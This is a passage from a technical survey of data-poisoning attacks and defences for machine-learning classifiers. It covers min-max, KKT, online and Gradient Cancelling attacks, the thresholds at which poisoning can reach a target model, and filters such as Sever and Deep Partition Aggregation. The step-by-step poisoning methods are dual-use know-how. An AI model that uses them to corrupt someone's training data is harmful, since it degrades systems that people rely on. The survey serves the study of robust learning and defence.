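| Ones and sevens | Implicit gradient | 0.7% | barely changed |
| Dogfish | Implicit gradient | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails | Min-max | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| Film reviews | Min-max | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| All ten digits | Min-max | 7.5% | 13.7% |

The filters failed where the earlier ceilings had been high and held on the ones and sevens, where the ceiling had been low. Dogfish looks like an exception, since the filters failed there even though its ceiling had been only 10% with ten times as much poison, and no earlier attack had exceeded 4%. The new filters were looser, removing 5% of the data instead of 30%. The attacker also optimized against the test images, and Dogfish has more features than training images, so overfitting may have contributed.

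The original relaxation was less effective, raising the error on the Enron emails only to 10.0% when the learner used the loss filter. Maximizing the total training loss produced poisoned points that the model did not fit. Such points increase the relaxed objective without harming predictions on clean data, and the filter can detect them by their high loss. Koh and colleagues added a constraint that the poisoned points must have a low loss under a chosen target model that does badly on clean data. As a model moves toward this target, it fits the poisoned points better and the clean data worse, so low loss on the poisoned points no longer conflicts with high loss on the clean data.

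The min-max attack was also faster than the implicit gradient. On the Enron emails it reached an error of 23.0% in 28 minutes, while the implicit gradient took 286 minutes to reach 17%. A third attack, which uses the KKT conditions to steer training toward a target model, did about as well as min-max. Unlike the other two, the min-max attack works only for indiscriminate poisoning, because it relies on the training loss resembling the loss the attacker cares about.

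Most of the filters assume that poisoned points are isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression with a fixed convex feasible set for each class, an attacker can do just as much damage with only two distinct points, one per class, each repeated. Repeated points are each other's nearest neighbours, and a model is more likely to fit them closely than to fit an isolated point. The nearest-neighbour and subspace filters therefore added nothing to the defence. The distance filter was essential, because without it there is no limit on how far out the poisoned points can lie.

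The loss filter cut the damage significantly when the attacker was wrong about the learner, either because the learner used a logistic loss instead of the expected hinge loss or because it made only one pass over the data. The attacks stayed effective against the other four filters. Keeping the training procedure private may therefore help a learner that uses the loss filter, although an attacker who expects a mismatch could plan for it.

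These results are lower bounds on what an attacker can do. On the ones and sevens with 30% poison, the implicit gradient attack raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points, even when it kept updating the filter. The attack that Steinhardt and colleagues built for that case raised it by 39 points.

### How a little poison does so much damage

On the Enron emails, 3% poison raised the error by about 21 percentage points. Koh and colleagues explain why error on the clean training data could not rise this much if the learner directly minimized the number of errors. The best model for the clean data makes at most 124 errors on the poisoned emails, because there are only about 124 of them. A learner that minimizes total errors therefore makes at most 124 more errors on the clean emails than that model does, an increase of at most 3 percentage points. With the hinge loss, which has no upper limit,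 one poisoned email can outweigh many clean ones. However, minimizing errors directly is computationally hard, and a bounded loss that approximates the error count is nonconvex, which would let the attacker aim for bad local minima.

The damage also depends on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, evaluated the min-max ceiling at the clean model, which gives a simple formula:

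error after poisoning ≤ clean loss + poison fraction × loss at the width of the feasible set

The width is how far F extends in the direction of the clean model's weights. The formula is crude, since in the small example it corresponds to the first round's ceiling of 6.18, but it suggests that data is harder to poison when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker's feasible set is narrow.

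They compared the best of several attacks on undefended support vector machines at a poison fraction of 3%:

| Data | Added error (points) | Class separation ÷ spread within classes | Class separation ÷ width of feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Census records | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Fours and nines | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron emails | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

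Adding the sphere and slab filters on the Enron emails narrowed the feasible set enough to raise the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but the error after poisoning fell only from 34.8% to 28.8%. The ratio for fours and nines is similar, yet poisoning reduced accuracy far less there, so a narrower feasible set does not make up for overlapping classes. Better features might reduce the overlap, which filters cannot change.

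### Defences proposed since

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters points by their effect on training instead of their position. To move a model far, the poisoned points need large gradients that point the same way. Sever trains a model, computes every point's gradient, and finds the direction in which the gradients vary most. It removes the points whose gradients lie furthest out along that direction, then retrains and repeats. If the clean gradients do not vary too much in any direction, Sever's error bound grows with the square root of the share of poison and does not depend on the number of features, a guarantee that distance filters lack in high dimensions.

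They tested Sever on the Enron emails against 96 variants of the attack by Koh and colleagues. With 1% poison, the worst variant for Sever raised the error to 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the worst variants against other defences. With 3% poison, Sever's worst error was 13.5%. Six variants were responsible for the higher error, because some of their poisoned points were classified correctly at first and so had zero gradient until Sever had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six.

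This is a large improvement, but the researchers added the third round after seeing the failures, and they used the true amount of poison to set the number of points to remove. The attack was also designed for other filters, so choosing the worst of 96 ready-made variants is a weaker test than optimizing the poison against Sever.

Later filters have also had problems. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes cleaning data using verified examples, describes an earlier evaluation of five ways to pick out clean CIFAR-10 images without trusted data. None was precise enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. Filters that compare the data with a trusted set did well only when that set had no poisoned examples. In five representative cases, performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned.

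*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) extends the ceilings to neural networks, where the convexity argument fails. Its method follows the training steps and computes, for every parameter, an interval that contains all the values an attacker could produce. The worst model within these intervals gives the ceiling. The learner can train as usual, except that it must clip large gradients if the poison is unrestricted.

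The intervals always contain the true values but widen quickly. Suppose the learner in the small example starts at w = 0 and takes steps of size 0.1. After one step, w lies between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on x. After two steps, the true range is 0.06 to 0.71, but the interval method gives −0.78 to 1.26 because it allows x to differ between steps and combines worst cases that cannot occur together. Sosnin and colleagues found that the ceilings loosened with larger models, and that useful ceilings often required larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual.

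On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the interval method never beat Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2020 defence that splits the data among many models and combines their predictions by vote, so one poisoned point can change only one vote. However, Deep Partition Aggregation required 3,000 models in the comparison, while the interval method typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

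*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) works with the bilevel program directly. It approximates a sufficiently wide network by a support vector machine and replaces training with that machine's optimality conditions. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it can certify that no permitted attack changes a given prediction. Unlike the min-max upper bound, this certificate does not count the loss on the poisoned points as damage, but its reliability depends on how closely the infinitely wide limit approximates the network.

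## Steering training toward a chosen bad model

The min-max attack on spam filters became much stronger once Koh and colleagues gave it a bad model to aim for. An attacker can also build the whole attack around such a target model, by splitting the bilevel program into two steps:

1. Choose parameters θ* that do badly on clean data.
2. Find poisoned points P in the feasible set for which training on C ∪ P returns θ*.

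The second step has no inner problem, because θ* is fixed. The condition for training to end at θ*, G(θ*, P) = 0, is an equation in P alone, and the attacker can check it by adding up gradients, without training a model. Any P that satisfies the equation makes training return θ* if the training loss is strictly convex, but training may end somewhere else if the loss is nonconvex.

### Cancelling the clean data's pull

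Suppose the attacker in the small example wants w = 0. At that weight, the four clean points contribute −4 to the derivative of the training loss and the penalty contributes nothing, so gradient descent would raise w. A poisoned point with label −1 contributes x(wx + 1), which is x when w = 0. The poisoned features therefore have to add up to 4. One point supplies at most 3, so the attacker needs two, and two points at x = 2 cancel the pull exactly. (A teacher with no clean data to counteract would need no points at all, because the penalty alone gives w = 0.)

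The attacker needs more poisoned points to reach a more harmful model. At w = −0.5, the clean data and the penalty contribute −6.5 to the gradient, and a poisoned point contributes at most 0.5, at x = 1, so the attacker would need 13 points to cancel this.

If the attacker has only two points, the damage depends on the target model. For each target, the table shows the pair of points that comes closest to cancelling the clean data's gradient there, and the model that training then produces.

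| Target w | Poisoned features | Trained w | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| −0.1 | 3 and 3 | −0.087 | 0.591 |
| −0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.286 | 0.255 |

The target of −0.1 is slightly out of reach, but aiming for it gives the best possible attack with two points. Aiming for −0.5 does about half as much damage as settling for 0. Koh and colleagues saw the first effect in their experiments, where missing an ambitious target sometimes did more damage than reaching a modest one.

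### The KKT attack

Their KKT attack applies this cancellation to classifiers with thousands of features. To find a target, they take test examples that the clean model fits badly, flip their labels, add several copies of each to the clean data, and train on the mixture. The resulting model has learned wrong answers to part of the test set. It should still fit the clean data fairly well, which makes it easier to reach, because its average clean loss is at most

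clean model's loss on C + (number of flipped points ÷ number of clean points) × clean model's loss on the flipped points

with both losses averaged. An example that the clean model fits badly usually has a low loss once its label is flipped, so the added term should be small. Their appendix, however, describes choosing examples whose loss is high after the flip, which would weaken this argument.

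On the Enron emails, they varied the loss threshold and the number of copies to produce 99 candidate targets. They dropped any candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, which left 48. They then ran the attack with each of these as the target and kept the most damaging result.

For each target, the attack minimizes the squared length of G(θ*, P), since the available poison may not be able to cancel the pull completely. The search is small because, as described in the previous section, two distinct points are enough against a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression. The proof has three steps:

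1. The poisoned points enter the equation only through the sum of their gradients at θ*. Any other points with the same sum produce the same model.
2. Within one class, the average of these gradients is a weighted average of gradients that feasible points can supply.
3. If the feasible set for that class is convex, a single feasible point can supply this average, using no more copies than there were original points.

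The third step is easiest to see for the hinge loss. A point short of the margin contributes −yx, so the average of several contributions is the contribution of the average point. With the logistic loss, the contribution is −yx times the probability the model gives the wrong label. Koh and colleagues average the points, weighted by these probabilities, and prove that the resulting point's contribution is at least as large as required. The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, so a real attack has to round the number of copies. For a support vector machine with k classes, they prove that k(k − 1) distinct points are enough. For the ten digits that is 90, which is too many for the KKT attack because it has to try different ways of dividing the poison among them.

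With two classes and the hinge loss, the search becomes convex once the attacker fixes how much poison goes to each class. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each target. On the Enron emails, the KKT attack took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, compared with 286 minutes for the implicit gradient attack. The highest error it reached was 22.5%. The KKT attack also depended less on knowing the test set. When the attacker had to use the training data instead, the error fell from 22.6% to 16.5% for the KKT attack and from 18.3% to 10.9% for the implicit gradient attack.

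Two points are also enough for logistic regression, but the search for them is no longer convex. For a target of w = −1 and a poisoned point x labelled −1, the point's pull under the hinge loss is x, up to the margin at x = 1. Under the logistic loss it is x/(1 + eˣ), which peaks at 0.28 near x = 1.3 and falls to 0.03 at x = 5. A local search over such curved functions can stall or settle on poor points. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, ran the KKT attack on logistic regressions with a gradient-based search and found that it usually could not poison them effectively.

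### Adding one point at a time

Their own attack builds up the poison gradually. Write ℓ(θ; x, y) for the loss on one point. The attacker starts with no poison and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model θ on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the feasible point where ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(θ*; x, y) is largest.
3. Add that point to the poison.

The target model fits each new point much better than the current model does, so training on that point moves the current model toward the target. The largest difference in step 2 also measures how far the current model is from the target. Suya and colleagues call this the loss-based distance, and the attacker can stop when it falls below a chosen value. Unlike in the KKT attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the number of poisoned points in advance.

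In the small example, with a target of w = 0 and labels fixed at −1, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Points added | Latest x | Trained w | Loss-based distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.800 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.071 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.087 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −3 | 0.031 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.049 | 0.16 |
| 5 | −3 | 0.020 | 0.06 |

The second point overshoots the target, and the third moves w back up toward it. The model gets closer overall, though not at every step. The attack also uses more points than it needs, since two points at x = 2 would have reached the target exactly.

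### Why it converges

The guarantee comes from online learning, as it did for the min-max attack. The simplest online learning strategy is follow-the-leader, which in each round uses the model with the lowest total loss so far. Retraining on the clean data and all the poison so far follows this strategy, if the first round's loss is the loss on the whole clean data set and each later round adds the loss on one poisoned point.

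No fixed model, including the target, can beat the learner's total loss over T poisoned points by more than the regret, α(T). But the attacker always picks the point where the current model trails the target most. If the regret is small, those gaps cannot all be large. After T points, at least one of the models trained along the way is within a loss-based distance of

[α(T) + K]/(γT)

from the target. K is how much worse the target does than the clean model on the clean data, penalty included, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the penalty. (The theorem in the paper's main text omits the penalty from K, but the proof includes it.) The bound applies to the best model so far, which may not be the latest one, so the attacker should keep track of the distance and stop at a good point.

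The theorem requires a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex penalty, or a strongly convex loss with a convex penalty. The regret then grows no faster than log T, and the distance shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T. The target must also be attainable, meaning some training set would produce it. In every round, the attacker must find the worst point, or at least one that achieves a fixed share of the largest loss difference. For the hinge loss, a solver can find the worst point exactly, because the difference between two hinge losses consists of linear pieces. For the logistic loss, Suya and colleagues had to use a local search.

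The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, in which the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. At 10,000 points, 1/√T is 0.01, while (log T)/T is about 0.0009. The paper does not derive the slower rate or specify which distance it refers to. It may refer to the distance between parameters. With a strongly convex objective, the gap in training loss bounds the square of that distance, so bounding the distance itself requires taking a square root. The slower rate would also follow if the regret grew like √T, as it can without strong convexity. For the hinge loss, however, Suya and colleagues prove that if features can take any value, the parameter distance is at most a constant times the loss-based distance, so both shrink at the faster rate.

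### How many points are necessary

The same comparison of losses gives a minimum number of poisoned points. Let L₀(θ) be the training loss on the clean data alone, penalty included. Any model θ that fits the clean data better than the target has a lead of L₀(θ*) − L₀(θ). Training will not return the target until the poison has erased this lead, and one point can erase at most the loss-based distance from θ to θ*. So

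points needed ≥ [L₀(θ*) − L₀(θ)] ÷ (loss-based distance from θ to θ*)

Every choice of θ gives a valid bound, so the attacker can keep the highest. If the learner averages the loss over all points before adding the penalty, as in the experiments by Suya and colleagues, each new point also strengthens the penalty. The denominator then includes an extra term to account for this.

In the small example, the clean model has a lead of 1.6 over the target w = 0, and one point can reduce that lead by at most 5.28. The lower bound is therefore 0.3, which rounds up to one point. The model with w = 0.071, which the attack reaches after its first point, has a smaller lead of 0.273, but one point can reduce it by at most 0.237. This raises the bound to 1.15, so the attack needs at least two points, which matches the exact answer.

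The bound holds for any loss, even a nonconvex one, but the denominator has to be the true maximum, so Suya and colleagues reported bounds only for support vector machines. They ran their attack again with the model it had produced as the target, and kept the highest bound from the intermediate models.

| Data and goal | Points used | Lower bound | Points used as a share of the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
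| Ones and sevens, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 9% |
| Census records, one group misclassified | 1,866 | 1,667 | 12% |

The attack on the census records aimed to make the model classify a cluster of low-income people as high-income. It used only 12% more points than the minimum needed to produce the resulting model. On Dogfish, half as many points as the attack used might have produced the same model.

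Suya and colleagues suspect that the attack causes the larger gaps, because the bound peaked midway through each run and more rounds did not improve it. This evidence is weak, since the bound could be higher for a model that the run never reached.

### Closeness and damage

A poisoned model can be close to its target without being the most harmful one available. On the ones and sevens, with a target model that had about 10% error, the attack by Suya and colleagues produced a model at a loss-based distance of 0.1 from the target, compared with 0.46 for the KKT attack with the same number of points, but the two poisoned models were almost equally accurate. When the target had about 15% error, the KKT attack did more damage, raising the error to 17.3%, compared with 14.1% for the attack by Suya and colleagues.

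On the census records, the new attack lowered accuracy on three groups of people to 0.5%, 0.0% and 0.3%, while the KKT attack left it at 15.4%, 6.9% and 20.1%. The new attack also worked much better on logistic regression, where both attacks relied on a local search. Suya and colleagues retrain the model after adding each point, so later points can probably make up for a poor earlier choice.

They also compared it with attacks that have no target model, using undefended classifiers for the ones and sevens. The clean error was 1.1% for the support vector machine and 0.9% for the logistic regression.

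| Attack and learner | Error at 5% poison | Error at 15% poison | Error at 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original min-max, support vector machine | 3.0% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| Suya and colleagues, support vector machine | 3.8% | 11.4% | 15.7% |
| Gradient-based, logistic regression | 1.8% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Suya and colleagues, logistic regression | 3.5% | 10.9% | 16.9% |

To save time, they repeated each point from the gradient-based attack ten times, although a check at smaller budgets suggested that this made little difference. They used the original version of the min-max attack, which has no target model, so the table doesn't establish which method is best.

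The lower bound is valid, but only for one particular model, and other models with about the same error can take far fewer points to reach. The bound was 3,850 points for a model aimed at a target with 11.2% error, but in these results the attacker reached 11.4% error with about 1,950 points, at 15% poison. A defender therefore cannot use the bound to conclude that an attacker with fewer than 3,850 points is harmless.

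### Finding a better target

Suya and colleagues got this stronger attack by choosing better targets. Koh and colleagues had always used the clean model to select the badly fitted examples. Suya and colleagues updated that model as they went, which gave targets with similar error but a lower loss on the clean data. For a target of about 10% error, the total clean loss fell from 4,941 to 3,233, and the number of points needed fell from 5,810 (slightly more than in the run above) to 2,432. The convergence theorem predicts this smaller number of points, because a lower clean loss reduces K.

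They also found that it often helps to aim for more damage than the attacker needs and stop early, as they did in the comparison above with a target of 15% error. The target model can also come from an inefficient attack. Flipping labels took 6,510 points to raise the error to 5%. When they used the resulting model as a target, their attack needed 1,737 points to reach the same goal.

None of this gives a rule for finding the best target. The attacker wants the most damaging model that the available points can produce, and finding it is the original bilevel program. Splitting the problem makes it easy to steer training toward a target, but the difficulty remains in choosing one. Attackers who try many candidates, as Koh and colleagues did, are searching the outer problem by trial and error.

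For neural networks, researchers now usually start with a trained model and use gradients to change its parameters so that its accuracy falls. They then look for training data that would produce the corrupted model. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, combine such targets with a refined version of Gradient Cancelling, and show that some targets cannot be reached when the poison fraction is below a certain threshold. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) uses target parameters to estimate how hard it would be to make a model misclassify one chosen input.

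### Networks, constraints and repeated training

The guarantees do not cover neural networks, and Suya and colleagues' attack failed when they first tried it on one. They wanted a small fully connected network to mistake ones for sevens. The loss-based distance shrank as intended, but accuracy on the ones fell by less than two percentage points, even with a poison fraction of 55%. The researchers don't know why, but suspect a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's goal.

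The attack worked after the researchers restricted the poison to real images of sevens labelled as ones, trained on all the data at once instead of in batches, and gave every model the same starting weights. It then did much more damage than random label flips. When the attacker did not know the learner's starting weights, the results varied widely, though the attack still beat label flipping. The attack remained unstable on convolutional networks.

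Some learners minimize a convex loss while restricting their parameters, for example to respect physical limits on traffic. The trained model can then have a kink as the data change, and no gradient exists there. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence*, use one-sided slopes instead. In their example, the attacker chooses x to maximize x + 2|x|, where |x| is the trained parameter. This objective has no derivative at x = 0, but it rises at a rate of 3 to the right and 1 to the left, so the attacker moves right. Their attack changes existing data instead of adding points, and they prove that it converges to any attainable target under certain conditions. They tested it in a simulated attack on a support vector machine that detects lane changes. The method takes the target model as given, so the attacker still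 has to find one.

Retraining after every point also takes time. The 5,458 points for the ones and sevens required thousands of training runs, which is practical for a linear classifier but not for a large network. Adding two copies of each point halved the running time on these digits and lowered the attack's success by at most 0.7 percentage points. Suya and colleagues also suggest replacing each full training run with a single gradient step, which has the same long-run guarantee in online learning. With a nonconvex model, that shortcut would again have the problem of judging poison by a model that has not finished training.

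## Which models poisoning can reach

A target model is useful to an attacker only if the available poison can produce it. Lu and colleagues gave reason to doubt that it can in their 2023 paper on model-targeted attacks. They directly changed the parameters of a convolutional network for handwritten digits by half their overall size, and accuracy fell by 24.8 percentage points. Total gradient descent ascent, with 3% poison, had moved the parameters of such a network further, by 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points. Either the search for poison was poor, or that amount of poison cannot produce the more harmful parameters.

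They call a target θ* reachable at a poison fraction ε if some permitted poisoned data make the total training gradient zero there:

ḡ(C) + ε · ḡ(P) = 0

Here ḡ(C) and ḡ(P) are the average gradients of the loss over the clean and the poisoned points, both computed at θ*. Apart from the penalty, this is the previous section's condition for training to end at θ*. A target reachable at one fraction is also reachable at every higher one, because the attacker can fill the rest of the budget with copies of clean points. Each target therefore has a threshold, the lowest fraction at which it can be reached.

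### The threshold for logistic regression

For a linear classifier, let m = y·w·x be a point's margin, which is positive if the model classifies the point correctly. The logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is −yx/(1 + eᵐ). The threshold follows in three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the reachability equation with w. Each point now contributes −m/(1 + eᵐ). Misclassified clean points contribute positive amounts, which the poison has to offset with negative ones.
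2. Find the largest offset a poisoned point can supply. The function m/(1 + eᵐ) peaks at m = 1.28, where it equals 0.2785. Beyond that, the target model fits the point so well that the point's gradient fades.
3. The poison can therefore offset at most 0.2785ε, so

ε ≥ τ = (average of −m/(1 + eᵐ) over the clean points) ÷ 0.2785

If the average is negative, τ is zero. For logistic regression, the constant is the number z for which z·eᶻ = 1/e, which also determines how many points a teacher needs. For a support vector machine, the constant is 1.

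If features can take any value, a poison fraction of τ is also enough. The attacker places all the poison on the line through the origin along ḡ(C), so that the poison's gradient points opposite to ḡ(C), and picks the distance at which the two cancel. Computing τ takes one pass over the clean data, while the lower bound by Suya and colleagues requires a search for the worst poisoned point.

Least squares has no such threshold. A point contributes (w·x − y)(w·x), which can take any value if the label can, so a single point can outweigh any amount of clean data. In the earlier teaching example, one point with a label of 104 moved w to 2 despite 100 clean points. Lu and colleagues let both features and labels vary without limit, but unlimited features alone would not remove the threshold. With the label fixed at −1, a point's contribution is never below −¼, so there is a threshold again. This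 is why the attacker in the small example needed 13 points to reach w = −0.5.

### Wrong answers are cheaper than high loss

In a logistic regression with one weight w and no penalty, where every clean point has x = 1 and label 1, any negative w misclassifies all the clean points. At w = −1, each clean point has a margin of −1 and contributes 0.731, so the threshold is 0.731/0.2785, or about 2.6 poisoned points per clean point. At w = −0.1, each clean point contributes 0.052, and the threshold is about 0.19.

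| Target w | Loss per clean point | Threshold, any feature value | Poisoned feature at that threshold (label −1) | Threshold, features from −3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 2.63 | 1.28 | 2.63 |
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.19 | 12.8 | 0.41 |
| −0.01 | 0.698 | 0.018 | 128 | 0.34 |

All three targets have an accuracy of zero. Shrinking the weight changes no predictions but makes the model less confident, so less poison is needed to offset the clean data. With unlimited features, an attacker with 2% poison could make every answer wrong, but only barely. An attacker who maximizes the clean loss, as in the bilevel program, uses poison to make mistakes more confident, which does not lower accuracy any further.

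The last column shows that targets with low thresholds require poisoned points with extreme feature values. If features cannot exceed 3, the threshold never falls below one third.

Conversely, a model can take a lot of poison to reach even if it makes the same predictions as the clean model. Lu and colleagues construct a data set of three points on which doubling the clean model's parameters changes no prediction. An attacker would still need poison amounting to two thirds of the clean data to produce the doubled model, because it is more confident and training on the clean data pushes it back toward lower confidence.

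To test the effect of scale, they halved their target parameters. At 3% poison, this raised the damage to a logistic regression for digits from 23.0 to 44.1 points, and to a convolutional network from 9.6 to 12.0. At a poison fraction of 1, the logistic regression lost 79.6 points with the halved target, but the target model was only 70.9 points worse than the clean one, so the attack had evidently missed its target and done more harm as a result.

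### Gradient Cancelling

Lu and colleagues' attack, Gradient Cancelling, refines the KKT attack of Koh and colleagues and works with any differentiable loss. It looks for poisoned points that minimize

½‖r‖², where r = ḡ(C) + ε · ḡ(P)

The vector r is the part of the clean gradient that the poison has not yet cancelled. For a poisoned point z, the derivative of this objective is Mᵀr/n, where M is the matrix of mixed derivatives of the loss on z and n is the number of clean points. The hypergradient, −MᵀH⁻¹g, also multiplies mixed derivatives by a vector, but computing r requires no inverse Hessian. The attacker computes ḡ(C) only once, and each step takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation.

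In the original small example with squared loss, suppose the target is w = 0 and the attacker has two points, both starting at x = 1. The remaining gradient, summed over the points, is x₁ + x₂ − 4 = −2. A step of size 0.25 moves both points to 1.5 and halves this gradient. Further steps bring the points to 2, where the gradient is zero.

The attacker makes each target by using gradients to corrupt a trained model's parameters, as described in the previous section, up to a set limit. A higher limit makes the target more harmful but usually raises its threshold. Lu and colleagues recommend preparing several targets, discarding those with a threshold above the budget, running the attack on the rest, and keeping the one that does the most damage on validation data. Their main experiments did not follow this advice at small budgets. They used one target per model, with thresholds near or above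 1, even for attacks with 3% poison.

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced gradient matching as a targeted attack. The attack starts from a clean model and computes the gradient that would train the model to give one chosen image the wrong label. It then slightly alters a few training images until their combined gradient points in the same direction. If the directions agree throughout training and the steps are small enough, each ordinary training step also lowers the attacker's loss. However, the attack aligns the gradients only at the clean model, and it matches their direction but not their size. It therefore influences training without fixing where it ends, whereas Gradient Cancelling tries to make training stop at a chosen model. When Lu and colleagues adapted both methods to linear regression, Gradient Cancelling produced the same target model at every poison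 fraction, while gradient matching produced a different model each time.

### Results on neural networks

Lu and colleagues retrained every model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and model | Points lost by the target itself | Reported threshold | Gradient Cancelling, 3% poison | Gradient matching, 3% | Total gradient descent ascent, 3% |
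|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 3.33 | 2.79 |
| Digits, fully connected network | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 2.82 | 1.50 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 6.01 | 5.54 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 5.53 | 4.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised ResNet-18's error from about 5% to 19%. Earlier attacks were therefore weak largely because they searched poorly. When the poison fraction equalled the reported threshold, the damage from Gradient Cancelling was within two points of the target's on all five models.

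Below the threshold, accuracy declines gradually. With 10% poison, the convolutional network for digits lost 20.1 points, most of the 24.8 points it would have lost by reaching its target. Poisoning below the threshold cannot produce the target's exact parameters, but training can still produce a different model that is nearly as bad. A high threshold for one bad model therefore doesn't show that a small attack is harmless.

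Much of the damage depends on poisoned inputs that fall outside the range of the clean data. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned digits to that range, the accuracy drop at 3% poisoning shrank from 22.8 to 11.3 points for logistic regression, from 6.1 to 3.3 for the fully connected network and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional one. These drops were still larger than those from either rival attack, but on CIFAR-10 the attack reduced accuracy by less than one point in the later test that required valid pixel values.

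### Against defences

Sever, which removes points with outlying gradients, reduced the convolutional network's loss from 9.55 to 5.55 points at 3% poison. Clipping the poison made it harder to filter out, and Sever lowered the loss only from 5.87 to 4.36 points, but the unclipped attack still did more damage after filtering. Sever also removed a smaller share of the loss at higher poison fractions. For logistic regression with 10% poison, the loss fell only from 63.8 to 59.8 points.

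*Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025) reports that Sever reduced the damage that total gradient descent ascent did to the convolutional network from 1.11 to 0.98 points. Sever removed a larger share of the damage from Gradient Cancelling, which suggests that the stronger attack's gradients are easier to detect. As in the earlier tests of Sever, neither attack was designed to evade it.

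Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, roughly halved the accuracy drop in tests with 0.8% poison, but splitting the data also lowered clean accuracy. With 1,200 models, the convolutional network's clean accuracy was 95.5% instead of 99.1%. The attack then lowered accuracy by 1.7 points instead of 2.8, leaving it at about 93.9% with the defence and 96.4% without. The defence also reduced the fully connected network's accuracy under attack, and only logistic regression gained, by about 2.5 points. However, the defence guarantees that for about half of the test images, no attack of that size could have changed the convolutional networks' vote.

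### Where the argument is weak

For a network, a point where the gradient is zero may not be a minimum. In a two-layer model that predicts w₂·w₁·x, for example, the gradient is zero for any data if both weights are zero, so this useless model counts as reachable with no poison. Training from random weights would almost never end there. Lu and colleagues note that the definition could also require suitable curvature or stability, but their threshold doesn't account for either.

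Even if the target parameters are a true minimum, training may find a different one. The retrained networks were about as accurate as their targets once the poison fraction reached the reported threshold. This is encouraging, but it does not show that they had the same parameters. Lu and colleagues also used the same random seed for every attack, so their results do not show how much the damage varies between seeds.

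For a network, reaching the threshold is necessary, but even a poisoned fraction above it may be far from enough. The threshold comes from the last layer alone and assumes that this layer can receive any features, but the earlier layers have to produce those features from an actual image. The gradients of the earlier layers must also vanish.

The reported thresholds are a useful rule of thumb, but they are not proven limits when there are more than two classes. The constant grows from 0.2785 for two classes to about 1.1 for ten and 3.1 for 200, which makes the threshold four and eleven times lower, respectively. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class threshold because it predicted their results better.

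In one of their tests, the target was a logistic regression that total gradient descent ascent had poisoned at a fraction of 1. The reported threshold was 2.33, although a fraction of 1 had already produced the target. Dividing by four gives 0.59, which removes the contradiction. With the same amount of poison, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the original attack. If the original training had converged, suitable poison existed and Gradient Cancelling failed to find it. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a target is unreachable.

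### Later work

Many learners now take a network somebody else trained, keep it fixed as a feature extractor, and train only a linear layer on top. This removes the first two weaknesses, because training the last layer is a convex problem. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on such learners on CIFAR-10. In one setting the extractor had learned from the same images without their labels, and in the other from ImageNet.

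Gradient Cancelling worked very well until the poisoned images had to stay close to real ones and within the clean range. A staged version of the attack then began by running Gradient Cancelling on the features, as if the attacker could supply these directly. For each poisoned feature vector, it next found the clean image with the most similar features and altered that image so its features matched the vector more closely, with a penalty on visible changes.

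| Attack with 3% poison | Extractor trained on CIFAR-10: points lost | Extractor trained on ImageNet: points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cancelling on images, unrestricted | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient Cancelling on images, restricted | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Gradient Cancelling on features | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Feature matching, stronger penalty | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, weaker penalty | 12.4 | 33.5 |

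The attack on features almost reproduced the target's damage, so the difficulty was finding ordinary-looking images with the required features, not the amount of poison. Feature matching partly solved this, but with the ImageNet extractor, about a tenth of the images it produced had abnormal pixel values that a simple range check would catch.

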